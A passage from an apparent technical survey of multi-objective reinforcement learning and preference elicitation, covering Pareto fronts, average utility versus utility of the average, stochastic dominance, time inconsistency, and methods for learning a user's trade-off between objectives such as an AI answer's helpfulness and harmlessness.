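| Hypervolume | 777.7 | 779.3 | 801.8 | 801.8 |
| Distance from true front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. The linear version reached 97% of the maximum with only two policies, so a developer who looked only at hypervolume would hardly notice that eight were missing.

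As the theory predicts, the linear version found only the two policies at the ends of the front. Their discounted scores for treasure and time are (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). These two are enough for a user who cares about averages. For example, the one policy that Pareto Q-learning missed scores (6.78, −7.46), while a mixture of the two ends with the same average time collects 15.9 units of treasure on average. But the linear version found no suitable policy for a user who makes a single voyage and wants a moderate treasure.

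Chebyshev's poor result is more surprising. A likely reason is that the method applies its formula to predicted future rewards at every step, although the shortfall of a whole voyage isn't the sum of the shortfalls of its parts. It also did worse than the linear version in a larger problem with three objectives and an unknown front. According to the results table, it found 9 policies and the linear version found 12, though the text gives 11 and 14. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run on that problem because there were too many combinations of states and actions. So even if a formula can represent a user's preferences, a learning method that uses it may not find the policy she prefers.

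### Utility of the average or average utility

A user who receives one answer experiences the scores of that answer, not an average over many runs. If she judges an answer by its lower score, the coin flip between A and C always gives her an answer worth 2, whereas B is worth 5. B therefore has the higher average utility, which the modeller finds by applying the utility function to each run and then averaging. The coin flip has the higher utility of the average, because there the modeller averages the scores over many runs before applying the utility function.

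| Utility | Coin flip: utility of the average | Coin flip: average utility | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½h + ½s | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| √h + √s | 4.69 | 4.41 | 4.47 |
| min(h, s) | 5.5 | 2 | 5 |
| h × s | 30.25 | 18 | 25 |
| h² + s² | 60.5 | 85 | 50 |

The utility of the average outcome always equals the average utility when utility is a weighted sum. A concave utility makes the utility of the average at least as high as the average utility, and a convex one, such as x² + y², makes it at most as high. With either kind, the choice of criterion can change the decision. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the utility x² + y². One lottery yields (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and another yields (1, 3) with 90% probability and (10, 2) otherwise. The first lottery has the higher utility of the average, 18 to 12.02, but the second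 has the higher average utility, 19.4 to 19.

The right criterion depends on when the consequences arrive. In an example from the same paper, a power plant with a yearly emissions limit can offset a dirty day with a clean one, so the average matters. If the city fines the plant for every day over the limit, each day counts separately. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* similarly distinguishes commuters with a monthly travel budget from commuters who can't be late on any day.

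For average utility, the Pareto front of average scores is no longer a coverage set. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants to balance a treatment's efficacy with her comfort, and whose utility is the product of the two. One treatment gives her (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another gives her (0.45, 0.45) for certain. The risky treatment has better averages on both objectives, but its utility is always zero, while the certain one has a utility of 0.2025. A doctor who removes treatments with dominated averages would therefore remove the one the patient prefers.

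In the running example, where each answer has fixed scores, the policies to store are as follows.

| Assumed family | Utility of the average, random policies allowed | Utility of the average, no random policies | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| Strictly monotone | A, C (and a coin) | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Randomizing between policies doesn't help in the last column, because a mixture's average utility is the weighted average of its policies' average utilities, which can't exceed the best of them. Most people use AI systems for one-off answers, and for those the developer therefore can't replace B with a coin flip between other policies.

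### Comparing whole distributions

Even a single policy often has uncertain results, as a treatment does. The developer then has to compare whole probability distributions to delete policies safely under average utility.

With one objective, suppose that for every score v, policy Y is at least as likely as policy X to score above v. Then Y has at least as high an average utility as X for every user with a monotone utility function. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. Equivalently, Y's cumulative distribution function F(v), the probability of a score of v or less, is never higher than X's.

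With two objectives, the natural extension defines F(v₁, v₂) as the probability that the scores are at most v₁ and v₂ respectively. Suppose policy X yields (0, 0) or (1, 1) with even chances, and policy Y yields (0, 1) or (1, 0) with even chances. These are the values of F at the four points that matter:

| | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Y | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

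Y's value is never higher than X's and is lower at (0, 0), so Y wins the test. But a user with the strictly increasing utility x + y + 2 min(x, y) prefers X, which gives her 0 or 4, an average of 2, while Y always gives her 1. A developer who trusted the test would therefore delete X, the policy she prefers.

For any utility function u, the difference in average utility between X and Y is

½[u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) − u(0, 1) − u(1, 0)].

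This is the same comparison of two coin flips used earlier to tell complements from substitutes, so it is positive for complements, negative for substitutes and zero if utility is a sum. The test is therefore valid only for users who don't treat the objectives as complements. For smooth utility functions, this means the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ is never positive.

Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues state this condition in their theorem about two objectives, but their later definitions leave it out and describe the test as valid for all users with monotonically increasing utility. They also present a second test as equivalent, which compares the policies' probabilities of getting a result that Pareto-dominates a given vector. The two tests disagree on this example. The probability of dominating (0, 0) is 1 for Y and ½ for X, but the probability of dominating (0.5, 0.5) is 0 for Y and ½ for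 X, so the second test deletes neither policy.

Röpke and colleagues are more careful and state the condition on the cross-derivative in their guarantee. They call it multivariate risk aversion, because a user who meets it avoids the lottery that contains the worst outcome. They also require the winning policy to have a strictly better distribution on at least one individual objective. X and Y don't meet this requirement, since each objective is 0 or 1 with even chances under both policies, so X is kept. But if Y yields (0, 1.1) instead of (0, 1), it meets the requirement and X is discarded, even though the user's average utility is 2 under X and 1.05 under the improved Y.

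The guarantee does not cover the patient with the product utility, who motivates their method, because the cross-derivative of a product is 1. The test happens to keep her treatment in their example, but it would not protect her if she had to choose between X and the improved Y, which give her average utilities of ½ and 0. The guarantee also excludes anyone who judges answers by the product of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) omits the cross-derivative condition when it credits Röpke and colleagues with proving the result for every strictly monotone user.

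Cai, Zhang and colleagues define dominance without the hidden assumption in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Under their definition, one policy dominates another only if its average utility is at least as high for *every* non-decreasing utility function. Equivalently, the worse distribution can be turned into the better one by moving probability only to outcomes that are at least as good on both objectives. Turning Y into X would mean moving probability from (1, 0) down to (0, 0), and turning X into Y would mean moving it down from (1, 1), so neither dominates. They prove that a policy which is best for any strictly increasing utility is not dominated under this definition. This definition seems right when the objectives could be complements, and people who want answers that are both helpful and harmless may well see the two that way.

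Keeping every policy that might be best for average utility takes a long time, even with the narrower test. Röpke and colleagues ran it on small random problems with two objectives. The largest problems had 15 states, four actions and at most seven steps, and each took 17 hours on average.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that survive the distribution test | 13 | 372 | 639 |
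| Share that also survive comparison with mixtures | 96% | 61% | 53% |
| Share on the Pareto front of averages | 40% | 6% | 3% |
| Share that are best for some weighted sum | 36% | 3% | 1% |

In the large problems, changing the criterion from averages to distributions multiplied the number of policies in the set by about thirty, while moving from weighted sums (linear users) to the Pareto front (monotone users) multiplied it by less than three. The counts are approximate because the algorithm merged similar distributions to save memory.

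### When no best policy exists

So far we have assumed that each user has a best policy. She always has one if the list of options is finite, but allowing random policies makes the list infinite, and then even a user with a strictly monotone utility function may not have one.

Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with two actions, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1). A policy that takes the first action with probability p has average scores of (p, 1 − p). The user's utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is positive. She cares mostly about y but doesn't want x to be neglected completely. If p is above zero, the utility of the average is

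p/2 + (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p/2.

Smaller positive values of p give higher utility, with 1.95 at p = 0.1 and 1.995 at p = 0.01. But at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility falls to 1. She can get as close to 2 as she likes but never reach it, so for every policy there is a better one.

The Pareto front therefore contains a strictly monotone user's best policy if there is one, but there may not be. In practice the loss is small, since p = 0.001 gives a utility within 0.0005 of the bound. The greater danger is that an optimiser keeps reducing p until the computer rounds it to zero, which halves the utility.

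No best policy exists here because the bonus starts just above zero rather than at a definite level. If the user instead required x to be at least 0.1, the best policy would be p = 0.1, even though her utility would still jump. The threshold user from the running example, who requires harmlessness of at least 4, also has a best policy, the mixture with averages (7, 4).

Rodriguez-Soto proves that a user with a continuous utility function has a best policy from any given state of a finite Markov decision process, as long as she cares about the utility of the average. In such a process, an agent moves between finitely many states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. The average vectors achievable from a given state form a closed and bounded set with finitely many corners, and a continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set.

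With average utility, however, the user with the bonus gets 1.5 from the first action and 1 from the second, so she wants the first action every time. More generally, if a task ends after a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible rewards, a best policy for average utility exists whatever the utility function. This is because there are only finitely many non-random policies to compare, and randomly mixing them can't give a higher average utility than the best policy in the mix.

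An endless task can still have no best policy. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent chooses at every step between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000), and each step counts a tenth as much as the one before. Utility is the sum of the two totals if both are positive, and slightly negative otherwise. The agent therefore has to take the small reward at least once, but it gives up less by taking it later. Taking it only on the first step gives a utility of 112.1, only on the second 1,011.2 and only on the third 1,101.1. Waiting one more step always increases utility, but if the agent never takes the small reward, its utility is negative.

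### Priorities without a utility function

Lexicographic preferences give one objective absolute priority. A best policy usually exists under these preferences, even though no real-valued utility function represents them when scores vary continuously.

Suppose both scores can take any value from 0 to 10, and a user always prefers the more harmless answer, comparing helpfulness only to break ties. No utility function can represent her preferences. At each level of harmlessness, she prefers a helpfulness of 10 to a helpfulness of 0, so the function would have to give the first a higher value, leaving a gap between the two. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because every answer at a higher level must have a higher value than every answer at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level would have a fraction of its own. But a sequence can include every fraction,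 while no sequence can include every number from 0 to 10, so there are too few fractions for all the levels.

Whole-number scores avoid the problem only if policies aren't random. One of Rodriguez-Soto's examples has three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the first objective has priority, the weighted sum 0.9x + 0.1y ranks these actions correctly. But a random policy that chooses (1, 1) 95% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise averages (0.95, 1). The user prefers (1, 0) because it is better on her first objective, yet the weighted sum gives 0.9 to (1, 0) and 0.955 to the random policy. Raising the first objective's weight to 0.99 fixes this case but fails for a policy that averages (0.995, 1). Every weight below 1 fails for some random policy, and a weight of 1 ignores the second objective.

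The user still has a best policy, taking (1, 1) every time, and maximizing 10x + y selects it. Rodriguez-Soto proves more generally that if preferences are complete and transitive and there is a best policy from each state, some utility function has the same best policies in that particular problem. Such a function is enough for many of a developer's purposes.

However, how large M must be depends on which answers are available. With the four answers, a user who puts harmlessness first wants C, and M × s + h is highest for C whenever M is above 1. If somebody adds an answer with helpfulness 9 and harmlessness 8.9, she still wants C, but M has to be above 70. A weight that was large enough when the developer tested the system may be too small when new options appear.

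Strict priority may also be more than anyone wants. Reward models give scores to many decimal places, so two answers would almost never tie on harmlessness, and helpfulness would almost never affect the choice. People who talk about priorities probably mean something closer to a threshold, above which more harmlessness no longer takes priority.

### Best at the start, but not later

A policy that is best when a task begins may no longer look best halfway through. Suppose a task has two steps. The first always earns (1, 0), and the second offers a choice between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The user's utility is x² + y², which is smooth and strictly monotone for scores of zero or more.

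| | Choose (0, 6) | Choose (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the total, from the start | 1² + 6² = 37 | 5² + 4² = 41 |
| Utility of what remains, from the second step | 0² + 6² = 36 | 4² + 4² = 32 |

From the start, (4, 4) is better, but from the second step, counting only what is still to come, (0, 6) is better. Mixing the two doesn't help on either criterion, so no policy is best from both states. Rodriguez-Soto uses this example for average utility and a similar one for the utility of the average.

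The problem can arise even when a user prefers balanced scores. Suppose a user who judges by the lower score earns (4, 0) first and then chooses between (0, 3) and (3, 1). Counting both steps, she should choose (0, 3), because it brings her total to (4, 3). If she counted only the second step, she would choose (3, 1), because the lower score in (0, 3) is 0.

Weighted sums never cause such reversals, because past rewards add the same constant to every option. When utility is applied to the average, strictly increasing functions of a weighted sum, such as the cube of h + s, don't cause them either, because they rank averages in the same order as the weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto proves that users with such utility functions always have a non-random policy that is best from every state.

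The result doesn't carry over to average utility, even with one objective. In Rodriguez-Soto's counterexample, the agent first earns 10 and then chooses between a certain 19 and a coin flip between 10 and 30. The user's utility rises steeply just above 10, so a total of 10 would be very bad for her. If we count from the start, the total is at least 20, and the coin flip has the higher average utility, 300 against 290. If we count only from the second step, the total could be 10 with the coin flip, and the certain 19 has the higher average utility, 181 against 155.

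Rodriguez-Soto calls policies that are best at the start but not later "contradictory", and wants developers to test for them because current algorithms evaluate policies only from the start. That check seems useful. But if the user cares about the total, the calculation from the second step is the wrong one to use, because it leaves out what she already has. An agent that keeps track of what she already has would find no contradiction in the table above.

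### Keeping count of past rewards

Researchers give the agent this memory by adding the running total of rewards to the current state, forming an augmented state. Cai and colleagues use this to turn maximising average utility into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the utility of its running total, adjusted for discounting. These rewards add up to the utility of the final total, minus a constant, so maximising their average sum maximises average utility. In the two-step task, the agent arrives at the second step with a total of (1, 0), which has a utility of 1. Choosing (4, 4) adds 40 and choosing (0, 6) adds 36, so the agent keeps to the original plan.

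When maximizing the utility of the average, a running total may not be enough to choose well, because the right choice can depend on what happens in other runs. Suppose half of all runs end at (10, 0), and in the other half the agent chooses between (0, 10) and (5, 5). If utility is the minimum of the two averages, the agent should choose (0, 10) because that makes the overall average (5, 5), though nothing in the run itself would suggest this choice.

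The running total has a practical drawback that researchers had overlooked until Vamplew and Foale (2026) pointed it out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. An agent that maximises a weighted sum needs rewards only while it learns, so the developer can switch them off once its policy is fixed. An agent with a non-linear utility generally has to keep receiving its rewards after deployment, because its next action depends on what it has collected so far.

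In their example, the first step yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and both lead to the same state. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The user's utility is the lower of the two totals in each run. An agent that knows the first reward can choose the opposite one and always reach (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state guesses wrong half the time, so its average utility is 2.

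This example also conflicts with a result of Rodriguez-Soto, who argues from an assumption he does not prove that users with continuous utilities also have a best policy for average utility that depends only on the current state. The lower of two totals is a continuous utility, yet here the best such policy achieves only half of what an agent with memory can. A best policy exists in this example, but it depends on the running total.

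In a video game or an online market, the rewards remain available after training. With robots, they may not. Researchers have trained robots to fold clothes or handle liquids by measuring the rewards with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers, which may be absent or broken where the robot ends up working. Some policies don't need the rewards after training, for example if nothing in the environment is random, or if all rewards come at the end, as with a chatbot that gets one set of scores for each finished answer.

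Vamplew and Foale suggest training a reward model to stand in for the missing signal. Because the real rewards are available during training, the model can learn from recorded examples, which is easier than inferring a reward from human preferences. But the model predicts averages, so it would output (2, 2) for the random first step, and the agent could not determine from this which reward it had received.

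The developer should therefore decide before training whether the agent will see real rewards later. Suppose the agent can also take a safe route that always totals (3, 3). If it sees real rewards, it should take the risky route and reach a utility of 4. If it doesn't, it should take the safe route for a utility of 3, because the risky one averages 2. If the developer trains the agent with real rewards and then replaces them with the model's predictions, the agent will take the risky route and arrive at the second step with a running total of (2, 2), which it never saw in training.

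## How much can be learned about a person if only monotonicity is assumed?

No user will read through hundreds of stored policies, so the developer has to infer which one the user wants from a limited number of her choices. The number needed depends on which utility functions she might have. If the developer assumes only that more is better, no fixed number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions. But methods that assume little more than this often find an option the user is happy with after ten or twenty questions.

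### Purchases that don't help to predict the next one

Suppose a shop records what a customer buys at various prices and budgets, and wants to predict what she will buy next. According to Zadimoghaddam and Roth, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2006 that if the customer may have any monotone utility function, no method can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases, whatever the distribution of prices and budgets.

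Suppose tea and coffee both cost £1 a unit, and a customer's budget is somewhere between £10 and £20. She might spend £10.00 entirely on tea, £10.01 entirely on coffee, £10.02 on coffee again and £10.03 on tea. Any such pattern fits some monotone utility function. At fixed prices, she can afford a smaller budget's bundle when she has a larger budget, but never the reverse, so her purchases can't contradict each other, which is the condition Afriat's theorem requires. Even after seeing her purchases at a thousand budgets, a shop that assumes only monotonicity can't predict how she will divide a budget that falls between two of them.

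The fat-shattering dimension measures this kind of freedom. To define it, we choose some budgets and a middle value for the amount of tea bought at each. A family of utility functions shatters these budgets with a margin of 5 if it can produce every pattern of highs and lows, where a high is at least 5 units above the middle value and a low at least 5 units below. The dimension at that margin is the largest number of budgets the family can shatter. In the example, the customer buys either no tea or at least 10 units, so with a middle value of 5 the monotone family can shatter arbitrarily many budgets, and its dimension at that margin is infinite.

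Beigman and Vohra also showed that learning becomes possible under a bounded-jump condition, which roughly means that purchases can't change abruptly. Suppose an extra £1 of budget can change the amount of tea by at most 2 units. Going from no tea to 10 units then requires at least £5 more budget, so the family can shatter at most three budgets between £10 and £20 with a margin of 5. The shop can learn something about a £12 budget from purchases at £11 and £13.

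Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume specific shapes instead. If utility is a weighted sum, the shop only needs to know how the weights of each pair of goods compare. When the customer buys a larger share of the available tea than of the available coffee, her weight on tea divided by her weight on coffee must be at least the price of tea divided by the price of coffee. Each purchase can therefore narrow the range of possible ratios. With n goods, about n² ln(n²/δ)/δ purchases are enough, up to a constant factor, to predict the next purchase exactly with probability 1 − δ, unless the sample was unrepresentative, which has a further probability of δ. For five goods and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,100 purchases, ignoring the constant factor.

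They also give a method for sums of concave terms with bounded curvature. It divides the range of each good into steps, and with ten steps the same calculation gives about 800,000 purchases. Both figures are upper limits that hold for any distribution of prices, and a typical shop would need far fewer. But the gap between them gives some idea of how many more purchases are needed when the terms can curve.

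### Recovering a preference from comparisons

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) reaches a much more encouraging conclusion. In its model, an experimenter, Alice, repeatedly offers a subject, Bob, a choice between two options. After each choice, Alice picks any preference that fits all of Bob's choices so far. The paper studies whether her picks converge to his true preference.

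Alice can eventually learn Bob's preferences from his answers if those preferences are complete, continuous and nearly transitive, and he is always better off when every score rises. These conditions allow for a user who judges by the lower score and a user who doesn't care about helpfulness at all. They exclude anyone who stops benefiting when every score rises, and also the user with the threshold utility "s if s < 4, otherwise 10 + h", because that utility jumps at s = 4. The options Alice offers must also come arbitrarily close to every possible outcome vector, and she must eventually ask about every pair of options.

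One of the paper's examples shows why monotonicity matters. Suppose there is one score between 0 and 1, Bob prefers higher scores, and no question includes a score of exactly 0. Alice might pick a utility function that starts at 1 for a score of 0, drops to 0 almost immediately and then rises steadily back to 1. If the drop ends below the lowest score she has asked about, the function fits all of Bob's answers. As she asks about lower scores, she can make the drop steeper, so she never has to give up the idea that a score of 0 is as good as a score of 1. If she considers only monotone utility functions, she can't make this mistake.

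Bob may also make errors. Alice can still estimate his preference by picking the one that conflicts with the fewest of his answers. If she draws the options at random and Bob is more likely than not to choose the one he prefers, the probability that her estimate is close to the truth approaches 1 as the number of questions grows. She doesn't need to know how often he errs, or on which questions.

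Recovering a utility function is harder than recovering a preference, because many utility functions represent the same preference. For example, min(h, s), min(h, s)/10 and min(h, s)/100 rank answers identically. But if Alice keeps dividing by ten, her estimates approach a function that is zero everywhere, which represents complete indifference. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives a similar example and discusses ways to fix the scale. One is to define the utility of an outcome vector as the number u for which the person is indifferent between that vector and (u, …, u).

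On this scale, answer A, at (9, 2), has a utility of 2 for the user who judges by the lower score and √18, or about 4.2, for the user who multiplies the scores. Chambers and colleagues prove that estimates on this scale converge to the true utility, even with errors in the answers, if there is a common limit on how fast everyone's utility can change and the probability of a correct answer stays above one half by some fixed amount. Like any utility function learned from choices without risk, the result describes the person's ranking but not their attitude to gambles.

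### Why both results are true

One difference between the results is that one concerns purchases and the other comparisons. But using comparisons doesn't by itself remove the problem that Beigman and Vohra found. For example, none of the outcome vectors (0, 10), (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on up to (9, 1) dominates another, so a monotone user may rank them in any order. If the developer splits them into five pairs and asks which outcome the user prefers in each, all 32 patterns of answers are possible, and the first four answers don't help to predict the fifth. When scores vary continuously, the developer can ask as many questions of this kind as she likes.

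The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of yes-or-no questions for which every pattern of answers is possible. It is the counterpart of the fat-shattering dimension for such questions. For monotone preferences it is infinite. For weighted sums of two scores it is 1, because two questions divide the possible weights into at most three intervals, so at least one of the four patterns of answers can't occur.

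Chambers and colleagues prove convergence for any VC dimension, but they can say how many questions are enough for everybody only when the dimension is finite. When it is infinite, Alice's estimate is still likely to be close for any given person after some number of questions. But that number may be a hundred for one person and a billion for another, and she can't tell in advance which kind of person she is dealing with. Beigman and Vohra wanted a single number that works for all customers and all distributions of prices, and no such number exists.

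Even with a finite dimension, tightening the guarantee takes many answers. In the later paper, the upper limit on the error in utility shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of answers and d is the number of objectives. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many answers with two objectives and 1,024 times as many with five.

These results all concern learning a person's preferences over every possible option, which a developer rarely needs. If A, B and C are the only answers on the front, two reliable comparisons are enough to find the user's favourite, though they give almost no information about how she would rank other answers.

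### Asking questions with a Gaussian process

With a few hundred options, a knockout contest takes too many comparisons, so the developer has to guess how the user would answer questions that nobody has asked her. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every outcome vector an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. It assumes that options with similar scores tend to have similar utilities. Their method works as follows:

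1. The system starts with a rough guess at the utility function and a lot of uncertainty.
2. The user compares two achievable options.
3. The system updates its estimates, allowing for some noise in her answer. Options similar to the winner usually go up, and options similar to the loser go down.
4. The system picks the option with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far. This may be an option with a high estimate or one with a lot of uncertainty.
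5. The user compares the new option with the previous winner, or inserts it into a ranking of everything she has seen. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until she is satisfied.

The system uses monotonicity in two ways. First, its initial guess is a weighted sum with equal weights, instead of the usual assumption that all options are equally good. Second, it adds virtual comparisons, which the user never sees because any strictly monotone user would answer them the same way. For each option it shows her, it records that she prefers the option to the worst possible combination of scores and likes it less than the best possible combination. If the front consists of A, B and C, these combinations are (2, 2) and (9, 9).

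In simulations with five objectives and 100 runs per setting, both additions raised the utility that the system reached after a given number of questions. The linear guess helped a lot at first, but keeping it throughout eventually gave worse results than using no such guess, presumably because it pulled the estimates towards a weighted sum that didn't match the simulated user's utility function. The best combination dropped the linear guess after five questions and kept adding virtual comparisons to the end. Zintgraf and colleagues measured the benefit in utility, not in questions saved.

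The simulated users all had additive utilities, with a rising curve for each objective, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for someone who treats objectives as complements. The virtual comparisons also enforce monotonicity only loosely. They put B and D between the two extremes, but the model can still estimate that D is better than B.

In a separate study, 50 participants recruited online chose between job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. Each participant played a character whose preferences the researchers had described. In one minute, participants answered about 15 questions when comparing pairs of offers, and 8 to 10 when ranking offers or sorting them into groups. They reached similar utility with each method, and ranking was the most popular. This version of the system started without the linear guess, so the study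 doesn't show how much that guess reduces the number of questions needed.

The most realistic test was in Amsterdam, where the city wanted to choose settings for traffic lights in one of its busiest areas. A simulator had produced results for 256 settings on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths for different kinds of traffic. Assuming monotonicity was enough to eliminate 181 dominated settings before anyone answered a question, leaving 75. A knockout contest among those 75 would take 74 comparisons. Two of the city's experts were satisfied after 20 and 22 questions when comparing pairs, and after 12 and 8 when ranking.

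Both experts ended up with the same setting when they ranked options, but with different settings when they compared pairs. Nobody knows which setting was best for them, and two experts is a very small sample. Still, 8 to 22 questions for 11 objectives is far fewer than the theoretical guarantees would suggest.

### When trying an option is expensive

The Amsterdam experts chose from a finished list, but someone developing a drug has to run an experiment to find out how each candidate scores on efficacy and side effects. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, therefore learn the scores and the utility function at the same time, and choose each experiment for its expected improvement in utility. They can also ask the person about hypothetical outcome vectors without waiting for experiments.

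In a second kind of question, the improvement request, the person looks at one outcome vector and names the objective that most needs to improve. This is in effect the objective along which her utility rises fastest. Her answers can quickly reveal the shape of her utility function. If it is a weighted sum with unequal weights, she will name the same objective at every outcome. Two answers are therefore enough to rule out such a function if she asks for more harmlessness at one outcome and more helpfulness at another.

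Their main model is a weighted version of judging by the lowest score,

u = min(x₁/w₁, x₂/w₂, …),

where the wᵢ are positive and add up to 1. With ten objectives, the average error in the weights fell to about 0.1 within a few tens of rounds, each with one comparison and one improvement request. The simulated people had utilities of exactly this form, which made the task easier.

Ozaki and colleagues also built a Gaussian process that enforces monotonicity more strictly than virtual comparisons do. It requires the estimated utility to have a non-negative slope in chosen directions at a finite number of points. They warn that such a flexible model may need more answers. However, when they simulated people whose utility was a sum of S-shaped functions, the simple model did no better than the flexible one on two test problems. This suggests that the flexible model may not need many more answers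 with two objectives, though it could with ten.

### Letting people state their limits and targets

Experts often know more than they can express by comparing pairs. A clinician planning brachytherapy might aim for more than 95% coverage of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%. She might also want the dose to the bladder to stay below 513 centigrays (cGy) and never exceed 601 cGy. Chen and colleagues turn such statements directly into a monotone utility function for each objective, with the limit as a hard bound and the target as a soft bound. They use these functions to produce short lists of treatment plans.

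An objective's utility is minus infinity below its hard bound. Above that, utility rises until the soft bound, then rises more slowly until it levels off at a saturation point. *ALMo* (2026), which describes a planning tool for cervical cancer, adds a parameter for how much slower utility rises between the soft bound and saturation. For example, a user might set a hard bound of 4 and a soft bound of 8 for harmlessness, with utility rising half as fast from 8 until saturation at 9.

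| Harmlessness | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −∞ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

This user rejects A however helpful it is. She has specified most of a curve with two numbers, without having to say how she trades harmlessness against helpfulness. But the modeller has assumed more than monotonicity. A curve with straight segments like these is concave everywhere above the hard bound, so it can't represent anyone with increasing returns there. It also can't represent people whose limits are negotiable. For example, a clinician who says "never above 601" might accept 602 for a much better chance of destroying the tumour.

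Chen and colleagues tested the method on treatment planning, engineering design and a language model that had to be both concise and informative, which they steered by adjusting the influence of two pairs of auxiliary models. In brachytherapy, their short list offered over 3% more utility than the next best method. However, the people were simulated, and both their trade-offs and their utility were derived from the same bounds. The test therefore shows that the method finds good options for people who fit its assumptions, but not how many people do.

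In a follow-up, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) let users revise their bounds. In each round, the system shows a few options and the user moves one bound. The system treats the new value as a noisy sign of what she wants, and also assumes the options closest to the moved bound interest her most. It then searches just outside her stated limits for options she might regret missing.

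In a user study, 21 online participants chose AI-generated magazine covers to match a given balance between realism and vivid colour. After two rounds, participants reached higher utility by adjusting bounds than by comparing pairs or ranking all the options, though the differences were only just significant. The difference between adjusting bounds and giving partial rankings wasn't significant. On a five-point scale, participants rated adjusting bounds as more expressive than comparing pairs (4.25 against 3.20) but also more tiring (3.75 against 2.75).

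The gap was wider in a medical test. One expert had 30 minutes to plan treatment for each of three past cervical cancer patients, with six objectives. The researchers divided each plan's scores by those of the plan that clinicians had approved and averaged the results. Setting bounds reached 1.11, and comparing pairs reached 0.80. For one patient, the expert used bounds to find a plan with 96.0% tumour coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 cGy, which beat the approved plan on both. When comparing pairs, the expert found it hard to improve on a dose of 556.3 cGy and coverage of 89.0%, which is below the 90% minimum in the example above. A test with one expert and three patients can't settle the matter, but it makes sense that people who already think in limits and targets do better when they can state them.

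### Choosing for the worst case

All of these methods estimate one utility function, or a probability distribution over several, and then act on the estimate. In preference-robust optimisation, the modeller instead keeps every utility function of an assumed shape that fits the person's answers, works out the lowest utility that each option could have, and chooses the option for which this is highest. *Preference robust optimization with quasi-concave choice functions for multi-attribute prospects* (Wu, Haskell and colleagues, 2022) does this for all monotone, quasi-concave functions.

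Worst-case analysis needs two conventions, because otherwise the worst case could be arbitrarily bad. The first assigns a utility of 0 to a reference option that is at least as good as everything in the questions. The second caps how fast utility can change. In the running example, the reference option is (9, 9), and utility can change by no more than the largest change in any score. Since B is 4 points below (9, 9) on both objectives, its utility can't be lower than −4. A is 7 points below on harmlessness, so its utility may be as low as −7, which is what a user who cares only about harmlessness would give it.

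Now suppose the user compares A with B and prefers A.

| Answer | Worst case before the comparison | Worst case after it |
|---|---|---|
| A (9, 2) | −7 | −4 |
| B (5, 5) | −4 | −4 |
| C (2, 9) | −7 | −7 |
| D (4, 4) | −5 | −5 |

Before the comparison, the developer would choose B. Afterwards, A is at least as good as B under every remaining utility function, and B is never below −4, so A can't be below −4. A and B now have the same worst case, and since the user prefers A, the developer should choose A. C's worst case stays at −7, because the user might care only about helpfulness.

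Quasi-concavity lets us infer something from her answer about options she hasn't seen. Suppose the developer adds an answer at (7, 4). With monotonicity and the cap alone, its worst case would be −5. Quasi-concavity raises this to −4, because the new answer dominates (7, 3.5), the midpoint of A and B, and a user with quasi-concave utility likes that midpoint at least as much as the worse of the two. This inference would be wrong for a user who prefers extremes.

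The calculation is practical even with many answers. Wu and colleagues sort the options by their worst-case values, from best to worst, solving a small linear program for each comparison. Fifty answered questions about 100 different options, plus the reference option, require on the order of 10,000 programs. Earlier formulations could, in the worst case, require a number of programs that grows exponentially with the square of the number of options.

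However, the method is less neutral than it looks. In the table, the worst case before the comparison is exactly min(h, s) − 9, so a developer who knows nothing about the user treats her as someone who judges each option by its lower score. The ranking also depends on the reference option. If the developer gave a utility of 0 to C instead of (9, 9), C would win even after the comparison, because its worst case would be 0 and the other options' worst cases would still be negative. Wu and colleagues prove that the size of the cap doesn't affect the ranking, but the units of the objectives do. If the developer measured harmlessness from 0 to 100, B would be 40 points below the best harmlessness score while C would be 7 points below the best helpfulness score, and C would win both before and after the comparison.

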